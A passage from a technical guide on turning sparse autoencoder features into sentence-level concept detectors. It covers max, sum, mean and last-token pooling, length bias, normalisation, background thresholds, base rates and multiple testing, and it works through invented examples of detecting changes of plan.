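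Three invented sentences show how much the choice matters. All tokens not mentioned in the table have an activation of zero.

| Sentence | Tokens | Active tokens | Maximum | Sum | Mean | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | one at 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 20% |
| B | 20 | eight at 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 | 0.6 | 40% |
| C | 40 | one at 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.15 | 2.5% |

The maximum ranks A and C equal first, while the sum ranks B first. The mean gives the order A, B, C, and the share of active tokens gives B, A, C. If each activation of 6 marks a real change of plan, the maximum ranks A and C correctly, and the mean puts C last only because the sentence is long. If the real signal is the weaker activity spread through B, the sum and the share of active tokens do better.

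Last-token pooling scores a sentence by the feature's activation at the final token, so the score is zero if the feature is inactive there. One reason to use it is that only the final token can draw on the whole sentence. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, cite earlier research in which the vector at a full stop contained summary information about the preceding sentence. But a feature may be active at "another" in "try another" and inactive at the full stop.

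*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that SAE features did much better with pooling. The researchers compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on the model's own vectors at the last token. The SAE classifiers won 2.2 per cent of the comparisons when they used last-token activations, and 19.6 per cent when they used each feature's maximum activation across the text. This advantage was partly unfair because only the SAE classifiers could use the whole text. When both kinds of classifier could choose between pooled and last-token versions, the SAE classifiers won 8.7 per cent.

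Studies that pool whole vectors instead of SAE features give the last token a more mixed record:

- Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, mostly in passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The best rule averaged 0.780 over three models, against 0.764 for the last token, but the gap grew to between 0.042 and 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty.
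- *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-14B that depend heavily on the task. In a banking classification task, accuracy was 85 per cent with the mean, 78 with the maximum and 34 with the last token. In predicting the next token, the last token reached 91 per cent and the mean 54.
- *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in sentences. The last token was best for the environmental task, which was the easiest, and the maximum was best for the other two.
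- *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) found the maximum worse than the last token in all six cases it compared, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the researchers had fitted their directions at the last token, so the result mainly shows that such directions don't transfer to every token.

The last objection doesn't apply to an ordinary SAE feature, because training fits its read direction to tokens throughout the text. When scoring a sentence with a single feature, it makes sense to use all the tokens in the sentence.

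### How length changes the score

Longer sentences give a feature more chances to be active by mistake. Suppose a feature *misfires*, becoming active where the concept is absent, with probability *p* at each token, and that misfires are independent. All *n* tokens stay inactive with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability that the maximum is above zero is

$$P(s_{\max} > 0) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a feature has a probability *p* = 0.01 of activating falsely on each token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false activation is 9.6 per cent in a 10-token sentence and 45 per cent in a 60-token one. A detector that flags a sentence for any activation would therefore have a much higher false alarm rate on long sentences.

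A higher threshold reduces the number of false alarms but not the relative effect of length. If only one misfire in 20 exceeds the threshold, *p* becomes 0.0005, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.5 per cent for the short sentence and 3 per cent for the long one, which is still about six times as high. In real text, misfires tend to come in groups. A feature that misfires on one word of a legal citation will often misfire on the next. This concentrates the errors in fewer sentences and makes the effect of length smaller than the formula predicts.

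The sum also depends on sentence length. If an average misfire has size *m*, misfires add *npm* to a sentence's sum on average, so a sentence six times as long gets six times as much. Misfires add *pm* to the mean on average, regardless of length, but a single correct activation of size *a* adds only *a*/*n*. The mean is also erratic in short sentences. One misfire of size 2 gives a 5-token sentence a mean of 0.4, while sentence C gets only 0.15 from an activation three times as strong.

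Retrieval systems show a similar bias. *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics* (2026) compared two of them. One keeps a vector for every token and scores documents by their best-matching tokens, and the other keeps a single vector per text. The first system's wrong results were much longer than the relevant texts, while the second's were closer in length. The systems use different underlying models, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

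The mean's dilution problem grows with the length of the text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) trained detectors to find made-up claims in long answers. On Mistral-Nemo, taking the maximum beat taking the mean by 8.1 AUROC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when the limit was 1,024. These detectors learned from whole vectors with labelled examples, but the mean dilutes a feature that is active at only a few tokens in the same way.

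Requiring more than one active token is a simple way to filter out isolated misfires. When Jiang and colleagues compare datasets, they count the documents in which more than one token activates a feature. If a feature misfires independently on 1 per cent of tokens, this rule reduces the false alarm rate to 0.4 per cent for 10 tokens and 12 per cent for 60. It would also reject sentences A and C, however strong their single activation.

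Length can also distort a test of a detector. If the sentences with changes of plan are longer than the others, a detector can score well partly by measuring length. For seven of the concepts in PoolBench, Agarwal rewrote passages that had the concept to remove it, and kept the two versions within 25 tokens of each other in length. When the texts to be searched vary in length, background statistics can correct part of the remaining bias.

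### The maximum against the sum

Der and colleagues compared the two rules on 2,000 conversation turns, using token-level features from layer 19 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each turn, they pooled every feature over all tokens and gave the labels of the 128 highest-scoring features to a language model. In one test, the model had to use the labels to pick the turn out of ten texts. The other tests measured how fully the labels described the turn, compared with a summary covering 24 properties such as topic, tone and structure.

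| Test | Maximum | Sum | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right text out of ten | 95.0% | 87.0% | Maximum |
| Pairwise wins for completeness, averaged over all opponents | 67.0% | 60.2% | Maximum |
| Average rank for completeness among five lists (1 is best) | 2.47 | 2.36 | Sum |
| Embedding similarity to the summary | 0.617 | 0.647 | Sum |

The first result is the clearest. Der and colleagues explain it by the rare, specific features that the maximum ranks highest, which often have labels that mention particular words. The results for completeness are mixed. Each pairwise figure is an average over comparisons with four alternatives, including lists from other kinds of SAE, so the maximum did not necessarily beat the sum 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers inspected the lists, they found the maximum far less reliable for high-level characteristics.

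All these tests depend on labels written by language models, and three also depend on a language model's judgement. One judge's pairwise choices fell to chance when the researchers supplied the beginning of its answer.

The tests also differ slightly from a detector's task. Der and colleagues compare many features on one text, while a detector compares one feature across many sentences. A rule that brings out distinctive details should help find brief events, but those details may be only wording, such as the word "wait", rather than meaning.

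In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the final layer of models built for document search and used the features like words in a search index. They report that summing each feature's token activations gave slightly but consistently better results than taking the maximum. They attribute this to repeated weak activations containing useful evidence that the maximum discards.

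But they don't use the plain sum. They take its square root and pass it to BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. In BM25, repeated occurrences add less and less, and long documents get lower scores. If *f* is the square root of the sum, *L* the length of the text and $\bar{L}$ the average length, the feature contributes

$$\frac{f\,(k_1 + 1)}{f + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,L/\bar{L}\right)}$$

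multiplied by factors that are the same for every document. The constants $k_1$ and *b* control the two corrections. With the common values 1.2 and 0.75, and length counted in tokens, the invented sentences A, B and C get 1.82, 1.66 and 1.22. B had twice the plain sum of A, but it now ranks slightly below it. The success of Latent Terms is therefore evidence for a damped sum with a length correction. A search also combines many features, so several weak matches can support one another, while a detector with one feature has no such help.

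Jiang and colleagues' data-analysis toolkit uses an SAE on layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They take each feature's highest activation in a document, and for some tasks reduce it to a yes or no. They say later work could refine several of their choices, including how to combine activations, so the toolkit is evidence that the maximum is workable but not that it is the best rule. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) also takes the highest activation over the whole text when it uses single SAE features to detect concepts.

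In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose to add up each feature's activations over the text, for tasks such as detecting toxic text, and record a 1 if the total exceeds 1 and a 0 otherwise. A feature with an activation of 0.1 at every token passes that cut-off after 11 tokens, so the length of the text affects this score too. They compared this rule with keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest features at each token and usually found small differences, but they didn't test the maximum over tokens.

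Descriptions of earlier methods can also conflict. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, describes its passage score as the mean of the token scores, while *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* describes AxBench's rule as the maximum. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing differences between classification studies' results to pooling alone, because the studies also use different features, classifiers and baselines.

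### Averaging before or after the encoder

A program can run the encoder on every token and average the activations, or average the residual stream vectors and run the encoder once. The second is much cheaper, but it gives a different result because the encoder sets some values to zero. With *w* for the feature's read direction and *b* for its offset, the two scores are

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sigma(w \cdot x_t + b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t + b\right)$$

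Suppose a feature's value before ReLU is 6 at one token of sentence A and −2 at each of the other four. Encoding each token before averaging turns the negative values into zeros, so the mean is 6/5 = 1.2. Averaging first gives (6 − 8)/5 = −0.4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the score no longer shows the match. With ReLU, averaging first can never give a higher score than encoding first.

With a JumpReLU cut-off, averaging token activations before encoding them can sometimes give a higher feature score than encoding each token first. If a feature's values on two tokens are 1.5 and 0.8 and the cut-off is 1, encoding first gives (1.5 + 0)/2 = 0.75. Averaging first gives 1.15, which passes the cut-off. Weak but steady activity can therefore contribute to the score even if some of it would fall below the cut-off token by token.

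Averaged vectors also look unlike the SAE's training data. Der and colleagues found that their token-level SAE's squared reconstruction error, as a fraction of the vectors' squared length, was 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on vectors averaged over a turn. Averaging first therefore calls for an SAE trained on averaged states. With a token-level SAE, the program should encode each token and then pool the results.

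### Brief mentions and sustained themes

For a brief mention, the maximum token activation is usually the best sentence score to start with. A change of plan may take up three words of a 40-token sentence, and the maximum gives those words the same score whatever surrounds them. *From BoW to CNN* (2018), a survey of methods for recognising textures in images, cites a theoretical analysis by Boureau and colleagues that found the maximum suits sparse features. However, a single misfire can set the score, and longer sentences have more tokens that can misfire, so the threshold has to allow for length.

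For a sustained theme, such as a formal tone or a long discussion of finances, the mean activation or the share of tokens on which the feature is active works better. The mean suits features whose stronger activations are more reliable, and the share suits features whose activation strength means little. The sum works when the texts have similar lengths, but otherwise it needs a length correction like the one in BM25.

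A long passage may need to be scored in two stages. To find chapters where people keep changing their plans, a program can take the maximum activation within each sentence and then compute the share of sentences above the threshold. This prevents one very strong activation from dominating the result. A chapter with 30 matches in 200 sentences, for example, scores 15 per cent.

It's worth saving the token activations, not just the pooled scores, because the user can then try any pooling rule on the labelled sentences without running the model again. They take little space, since half a million tokens give half a million numbers per feature, most of them zero.

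## Normalising sentence scores and setting a threshold

A sentence score of 0.6 could be unusually high for one feature and ordinary for another. Researchers use "normalisation" for three adjustments: scaling the model's vectors before the SAE reads them, putting different features on one scale, and making sentences comparable within a document or between documents. The term "normalised activations" in a paper may refer to any of them.

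### Scaling the vectors before the SAE

SAE training often starts by rescaling the residual stream vectors. Templeton and colleagues multiplied every vector by one constant, chosen to make the average squared length equal the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical vector then has a length of about 64. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead adjusts each coordinate separately, subtracting its mean over the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.

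Anyone using a published SAE has to scale the input vectors as its makers did, because the encoder's offset doesn't change with the vectors' length. Suppose an SAE expects vectors at half their original length, and a feature has an offset of −3. At some token, the dot product of the original vector and the feature's read direction is 4. With the right scaling, the feature gets 2 − 3 = −1, which ReLU turns into zero. Without scaling, it gets 4 − 3 = 1, which is a false positive. Halving the scores afterwards would only reduce the false positive to 0.5.

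A single constant also leaves the differences in length between tokens as they were. The product inside the encoder is

$$w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the read direction *w* and the vector *x*. If two vectors are at the same angle to the feature's direction, the longer one gets the larger product. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) points out that lengths in the residual stream are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few vectors are far longer than the rest. It removes $\lVert x \rVert$ from the score when training the SAE, and reports that this recovers features for content, based on eight classification tasks at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

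That solution requires a new SAE. With an existing one, the user can at least check whether a feature's scores rise with vector length. A strong correlation suggests the score partly measures vector length. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) does this check for features from layer 12 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B.

### Putting different features on one scale

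The units of a feature's activation are partly arbitrary, since a longer write direction can make up for smaller activations. Templeton and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each activation by the length of the write direction. But features still differ in how often and how strongly they are active, so users need to compare each score with the same feature's scores on a *background corpus*, ordinary text in which the concept is mostly absent. The background sentences should resemble the text to be searched, and users should process them with the same windows and pooling rule.

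For a sentence score *s*, three simple scales are division by the maximum, the z-score and the percentile:

$$\frac{s}{M} \qquad\qquad z = \frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad P(s) = \frac{\text{background scores below } s}{N}$$

Here *M*, μ and σ are the maximum, mean and standard deviation of the feature's background scores, and *N* is the number of background sentences.

The invented sentences A, B and C have mean-pooled scores of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.15. If 950 of 1,000 background sentences score 0 and the other 50 score 0.4, the background mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about 0.087.

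| Sentence | Score | Divided by maximum | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3.0 | 13.5 | 100 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 100 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 95 |
| Background sentence with activity | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 95 |

If the scores followed a bell curve, only about 1 sentence in 30,000 would have a z-score above 4. Here, 50 of the 1,000 ordinary sentences do. The z-scores still measure distance from the mean in standard deviations, but we can't convert them to probabilities with standard normal tables. Most SAE features are zero on most text, so their scores will rarely follow a bell curve.

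Dividing by the maximum is easy to understand and works well for displaying several features on one chart, but it lets a single sentence set the scale. If a larger background corpus contained one sentence scoring 6, sentence A's normalised score would drop from 3.0 to 0.2, although neither the feature nor the sentence had changed. The maximum also tends to rise as the corpus grows, so scores normalised against corpora of different sizes aren't comparable.

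Z-scores use the whole background, which makes them useful for comparing or adding up features. However, they depend heavily on how rare a feature is. Suppose a feature scores 4 on half of all sentences and 0 on the rest. Its mean and standard deviation are both 2, so a raw score of 4 gives a z-score of only 1. More generally, if a feature takes just one value above zero, on a share *p* of sentences, then an active sentence has

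$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

If a feature misfires on 1 background sentence in 1,000 and scores zero on the rest, that misfire has a z-score of nearly 32, however weak the activation. If the feature is never active in the background, the standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. The best remedy is a larger background corpus. A common fix for skewed data, replacing the mean and standard deviation with the median and median absolute deviation, fails here because both are zero whenever more than half the scores are zero.

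*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* standardises differently. It divides its examples into four classes, averages log(1 + activation) within each class, and converts each feature's four averages into z-scores. The highest possible z-score among four values is √3 (about 1.73), if the population standard deviation is used. A feature with averages of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 reaches this limit, as does one with averages of 3, 0, 0 and 0. The study also requires a feature to be active on at least 5 per cent of the target class, which removes some features that score highly by chance but not those that are consistently weak. It presents the results as exploratory and reports no significance tests for them.

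Percentiles make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and they give a false alarm rate directly. But they can't distinguish scores that exceed every background score, such as those of sentences A and B. Sentence C gets the same percentile as the background misfires, because no background score lies between 0 and 0.4. With a corpus of 1,000 sentences, percentiles also can't resolve differences smaller than 0.1 per cent.

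For one feature and a fixed background, all of these scales keep the sentences in the same order, apart from ties. The scales matter when combining features or setting a single threshold for several of them.

### Comparing sentences within a document

A z-score can also use the mean and standard deviation of the document itself:

$$z_D = \frac{s-\mu_D}{\sigma_D}$$

Normalising sentence scores within each document shows where a feature is unusually active for that document. It can remove constant effects of genre or layout, such as a feature's slight activity throughout any transcript with speaker names.

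But normalising within each document also hides a theme that runs through the whole text. Suppose one document has 100 sentences about changing plans, half scoring 1.1 and half 1.3. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so every sentence has a z-score of −1 or 1. A second document has 99 sentences scoring 0 and one false positive scoring 0.4, which gets a z-score of about 9.9. Sorting by z-score would rank that false positive above every sentence in the first document.

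Against the background corpus above, the first document's sentences have z-scores between 12 and 15, and the misfire has a z-score of 4.4. A detector should therefore use the background scale to decide whether a document contains the concept, and can then use the within-document scale to locate the peaks.

### Rarity weights and damping

Search engines have long adjusted for rarity with *inverse document frequency* (IDF), which gives more weight to words found in few documents. Clavié and colleagues apply it to SAE features:

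$$\text{IDF} = \log\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}$$

*N* is the number of documents (or sentences), and *n* is the number in which the feature is active. The next table assumes 100,000 sentences and a feature with one value above zero.

| Share of sentences active | z-score of an active sentence | IDF weight |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 6.9 |

For such a feature, the IDF weight is almost exactly twice the logarithm of the z-score. Both increase with rarity, but the logarithm keeps very rare features from dominating. The IDF weight is negative for any feature active in more than half the sentences, so the feature's presence counts as evidence against a match. Many search programs avoid this by setting the minimum weight to zero.

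IDF helps only when several features contribute to one score. With a single feature, it multiplies every sentence's score by the same number.

Damping keeps a few very large activations from outweighing everything else. The square root reduces scores of 100 and 1 to 10 and 1, and log(1 + *s*) reduces them to about 4.6 and 0.7. However, strong activations may be the most reliable ones, and damping makes them count for less relative to weak ones. Clavié and colleagues, who combine the square root with BM25, set the constant $k_1$ to 8 by default instead of the usual 1.2, so BM25 flattens large values less. In a text of average length, raising a feature's damped score from 1 to 16 multiplies its contribution by 6, compared with about 2 at a $k_1$ of 1.2.

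On five retrieval datasets, the average ranking quality (nDCG@10, where 1 is perfect) was 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a plain dot product, which multiplies matching activations and adds the results. BM25's advantage ranged from 0.04 to 0.36 across the datasets. BM25 changes the rarity weights, the damping and the length correction together, so this result doesn't show which change helps most.

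### Dense features

Rarity weights reduce the influence of *dense features*, those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. A common alternative is to drop them. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which tests SAE features as concept detectors for text and images, filters out features that are active on nearly all samples, active on none, or only weakly active.

A feature with a density of 10 per cent would be active somewhere in 88 per cent of 20-token sentences if its active tokens were spread at random. Recording only whether the feature is active would then give almost no information about a sentence. The same problem affects the document counts that Jiang and colleagues use to compare datasets, because a dense feature would be present in nearly every document of both datasets, even if one contained far more of the concept.

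Dense features seem to reflect something in the model, such as a token's position, its part of speech or how uncertain the model is about the next token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether faulty training produces dense features, using layer 25 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense features from the model's vectors. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense features. When they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features instead, dense features appeared as before.

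Dense features in the middle layers cause the most trouble for detection. Some stay active over long runs of tokens and seem to follow the main topic. Sun and colleagues show two features from layer 12 that read almost opposite directions. In one text, one was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another, they separated healthcare from a press conference.

To test this, the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's vectors and had a language model judge which of the two features the resulting continuation resembled. The judge rated 4 per cent of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 71 per cent when the examples came from other texts. The researchers say they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words. But a user who found one of these features in a single transcript might easily label it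 "changes of plan", then find that it tracks a different subject in the next transcript. Testing on several unrelated documents would expose this.

Removing common features can also make retrieval worse. When Clavié and colleagues removed the most frequently active 1 per cent of features, retrieval quality fell by 1 per cent, and when they removed 10 per cent, it fell by about 8 per cent. If a single feature is meant to detect a rare event, frequent activation is a good reason to choose a different one. When many features together describe a theme, reducing the weight of the common ones looks safer than removing them.

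### Drift with position

Some dense features respond to a token's position in the text. Sun and colleagues ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 2B and measured how each dense feature's direction varied with the distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. Features that track position within a sentence or paragraph occurred mostly before layer 10 of 26, while those that track distance from the start of the text occurred throughout the model.

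A concept feature's activations can also drift slightly across the window, because position affects the vectors from which they are computed. Suppose a user sets a threshold using background sentences from the first 200 tokens of each window, and 1 per cent exceed it. If 3 per cent of background sentences exceed it after token 800, the false alarm rate will be three times as high there. The user may then mistake the extra matches for a pattern in the document.

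The remedy for scores that drift with position is to take background sentences from all positions and calculate the mean, or the percentiles, of their scores separately for each range of positions. It is better to estimate drift from the background than from the document being searched, because subtracting the document's own trend could remove a real pattern, such as people changing their plans more often towards the end of a meeting.

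### Smoothing over neighbouring sentences

Averaging each score with those of its neighbours can make a sustained theme easier to see. With *h* neighbours on each side, the smoothed score of sentence *j* is

$$\tilde{s}_j = \frac{1}{2h+1}\sum_{i=-h}^{h} s_{j+i}$$

If random errors are independent from one sentence to the next, averaging the scores of three sentences reduces the standard deviation of the error by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Averaging barely lowers the score of a theme that lasts for 20 sentences.

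Smoothing removes most of a brief event's score. Sentence A scores 1.2, but if its neighbours score 0, smoothing over three sentences gives each a score of 0.4, the same as a misfire in the unsmoothed background. The user must therefore smooth the background as well and set a new threshold. For a single change of plan, it is usually better to leave the scores unsmoothed and merge matches in adjacent sentences into one event.

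*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) also looks for activity near a passage, but without averaging. It searches for features of fiction writing in 3,600 generated texts, using a language model to mark the tokens that express a concept. It then considers features that are active on those tokens or close to them, because some features respond to the text just before or after.

Wang and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether smoothing suits a feature. They measure how often the feature is active in both of two adjacent passages from the same document, then subtract how often it is active in both of two passages of the same lengths from different documents. The subtraction corrects for dense features, which are often active in both passages by chance. If the difference is close to zero, the feature's activity doesn't persist and smoothing will mostly blur it.

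### Setting the threshold from background text

A user can choose an acceptable false alarm rate and then find the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms among the background sentences within that rate. In the invented case, if a match has to score above the threshold, a threshold of 0 flags the 5 per cent of background sentences that score 0.4, and a threshold of 0.4 flags none. No threshold in between gives a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, because the background sentences have only two different scores. At 0.4, the detector matches sentences A and B but misses C.

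If a detector raises no false alarms in 1,000 sentences, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the standard rule of thumb that the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of sentences. The background may also contain sentences that express the concept. If 0.4 per cent do and the detector finds 80 per cent of them, about a third of the 1 per cent of sentences above the threshold are correct matches. The threshold is then stricter than intended, which lowers recall. Reading the highest-scoring background sentences will show whether this has happened.

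Wang and colleagues followed this general approach for whole documents. Before testing, they fixed each feature's cut-off so that at most 5 per cent of 208 background documents exceeded it. That allows 10 documents above the cut-off, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per cent.

In the main test, a document's score was its highest token activation. A further test checked how much this scoring procedure mattered. It used the same 208 documents but pooled token activations within 128-token passages, took the highest passage score and set new cut-offs. For the BatchTopK feature chosen to detect revisions of a plan, recall fell by 31 percentage points. Among passages that contained familiar words without a revision, the share that the feature correctly rejected rose by 24 points. The pooling and the cut-off changed together, so we can't attribute these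 changes to either one. But the difference between two dictionaries could easily be smaller than the effect of such choices.

Other researchers use different rules. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on synthetic data whose true features are known, counts any activation above zero. *MetaSAEs* (2026) replaces BatchTopK's selection across a batch with a separate fixed threshold for each feature, set using 5 million tokens so that the feature is active about as often as before.

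| Study | Rule for an active feature or a match | Basis for the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* | Activation above zero | Fixed in advance |
| Jiang and colleagues | More than one active token in a document, when comparing datasets | Fixed in advance |
| *MetaSAEs* | Value above the feature's own threshold | Activity rate under BatchTopK |
| Wang and colleagues | Document score above the feature's own cut-off | At most 5% of background documents |
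| *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* | Not stated for its feature search | Not stated |

Only one of these rules controls the false alarm rate on ordinary text. *MetaSAEs* reproduces how often a feature is active, whether or not that activity is correct. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* doesn't report whether its search puts activations on a common scale before ranking features. No published test seems to compare maximum scaling, both kinds of z-score and percentiles on the same labelled sentences, so the advice here is based mainly on the arithmetic.

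Some experimental evidence supports a high threshold. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* argues that the highest activations carry the reliable part of a concept's signal. For SAE features, its detection results were similar whichever fraction of those activations it used, which suggests that the exact cut-off may matter less once it is high enough.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a text has 5,000 sentences, of which 20 revise a plan, and a detector has 80 per cent recall and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It finds 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 4,980. Its precision is 16/66, or 24 per cent. With recall *r*, false alarm rate α and a share π of sentences that express the concept,

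$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

The next table keeps recall at 80 per cent to show the effect of the false alarm rate alone. In practice, recall would fall as the threshold rose.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Correct matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 249 | 16 | 6% |
| 1% | 50 | 16 | 24% |
| 0.3% | 15 | 16 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 16 | 76% |

Confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent takes a large background corpus, since 10,000 sentences would produce only about 10 false alarms. If people will read every match, a precision of 24 per cent may be good enough, because they would read 66 sentences instead of 5,000 and find most of the cases.

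The problem often goes unnoticed on labelled test sets because they contain as many positive examples as negative ones. On a balanced set, the same detector would have a precision of nearly 99 per cent. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a calibrated version of F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The calibrated version replaces the test set's share of positive examples with one the user chooses, which can be the share expected in the real text.

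The correction doesn't make up for a lack of examples. In simulations, *Steering LLMs?* found that the calibrated score varied widely when there were few positive examples. In one simulated case, the best threshold accepted only the strongest positive examples but produced far fewer false alarms. Such a strict threshold may suit a concept found in 20 of 5,000 sentences.

### What scanning thousands of features adds

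Using several detectors at once increases the number of false alarms. If 50 features each have a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and their errors are independent, about 39 per cent of ordinary sentences will trigger at least one of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of features, so limiting the combined rate to 1 per cent requires a rate of 0.02 per cent for each feature. At that rate, even a background corpus of 10,000 sentences would contain only two false alarms per feature.

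An unrelated feature can also look like a good detector by chance when there are few labelled examples. Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features, none related to changes of plan, and each is active on a random 5 per cent of sentences. With only five labelled changes of plan, about 76 features would be active on at least three of them, which is a recall of at least 60 per cent. With 20 labelled changes of plan, the chance that even one feature would reach 60 per cent is about one in a million.

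Real features have different densities and are often correlated, so these figures are only a guide. But they show why a few dozen varied examples help more than a complicated scoring rule, and they give another reason to run a final test on held-out sentences.

Statistical methods can also limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected features that have no relation to the labels. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts model-X knockoffs, a method that creates an artificial copy of each feature. The copy has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the labels, so a real feature should predict the labels better than its copy does. The number of copies that predict the labels better than their originals gives an estimate of how many features were selected by chance.

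Creating the copies requires estimating how all the features vary together, which isn't feasible with tens of thousands of features and a small labelled set. The study therefore first keeps only the features with the highest average activation. This favours dense features and could discard a feature active on one sentence in a thousand before the test begins. Someone looking for changes of plan would need to shorten the list differently, for example with a separate set of labelled sentences.

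None of these corrections removes a feature for the word "wait". If the word often accompanies changes of plan in the labelled sentences, the association is real and will probably recur in new sentences from the same source.

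## Finding features for a concept and checking their labels

A dictionary of 65,536 features may contain one feature for a concept such as a change of plan, several that each cover part of it, or none. Users can look for candidates by searching the labels, comparing texts with and without the concept, correlating feature scores with people's ratings, or fitting a classifier that uses only a few features. All four methods can return a feature for something that often appears alongside the concept instead of the concept itself.

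### Searching the labels

Published dictionaries often have a label for every feature. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many of these dictionaries, provides labels that a language model wrote after reading texts that activate each feature. Searching the labels for "change of plan" takes seconds and needs no labelled sentences.

A keyword search of feature labels misses a suitable feature if its label uses different words from the query, such as "trying alternatives after failure". Comparing embeddings of the query and the labels, instead of their words, reduces this problem. Label search also returns features whose labels are wrong or too broad, such as a feature for the word "wait" with the label "reconsidering a decision". It can quickly collect a few dozen candidates, but it is a poor way to choose between them.

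### Contrasting texts with and without the concept

With labelled sentences, a user can score every feature on both groups and rank the features by how far the groups differ. *Cohen's d* is the difference between the two mean scores, measured in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{s_p} \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)\,v_1 + (n_0-1)\,v_0}{n_1+n_0-2}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_1$, $v_1$ and $n_1$ are the mean, variance and number of scores for sentences with the concept, and $\bar{s}_0$, $v_0$ and $n_0$ are the same for sentences without it. *ROC-AUC*, the AUROC of the pooling studies, compares a random sentence from each group and counts a tie as half:

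$$\text{AUC} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

Both measures can mislead when the concept is rare. The next table compares two invented features on 100 sentences that revise a plan and 100 that don't. Its last two rows apply the same rates to a document of 10,000 sentences, 50 of which revise a plan.

| | Feature P | Feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a revision | 30 score 6, the rest 0 | 80 score 2, the rest 0 |
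| Sentences without one | All score 0 | 40 score 2, the rest 0 |
| Cohen's d | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Correct matches in the document | 15 | 40 |
| False alarms in the document | 0 | 3,980 |

Cohen's d is nearly the same for the two features, and ROC-AUC is higher for Q, which would be useless as a detector because its precision is 1 per cent. For a feature with only one value above zero, recall *r* and false alarm rate α, the AUC is ½ + (*r* − α)/2. A gain of one percentage point in recall therefore offsets a rise of one point in the false alarm rate, although in this document that adds about 100 wrong sentences for half a correct one. Recall at a fixed, low false alarm rate is a better basis for ranking features, and d or AUC should be used only for initial screening.

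A contrast also picks up any other difference between the two collections. If the revisions come from a model's written reasoning and the comparison sentences from an encyclopedia, the top features may mark the first person, informal punctuation or mathematics. The comparison sentences should therefore resemble the revisions in topic, length and source.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter contrast, searching for features of five relations at once: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking (revising a plan), conditional assumption and induction. They ranked each feature by its weighted activation rate on the target relation minus its highest rate on any other relation or on ordinary text. Ignoring the weights, a feature active on 60 per cent of backtracking passages, 45 per cent of planning passages and 5 per cent of ordinary text would score 15 points for backtracking. If only the rate on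 ordinary text were subtracted, it would score 55, and a general planning feature could be mistaken for a backtracking feature.

### Graded ratings and sparse classifiers

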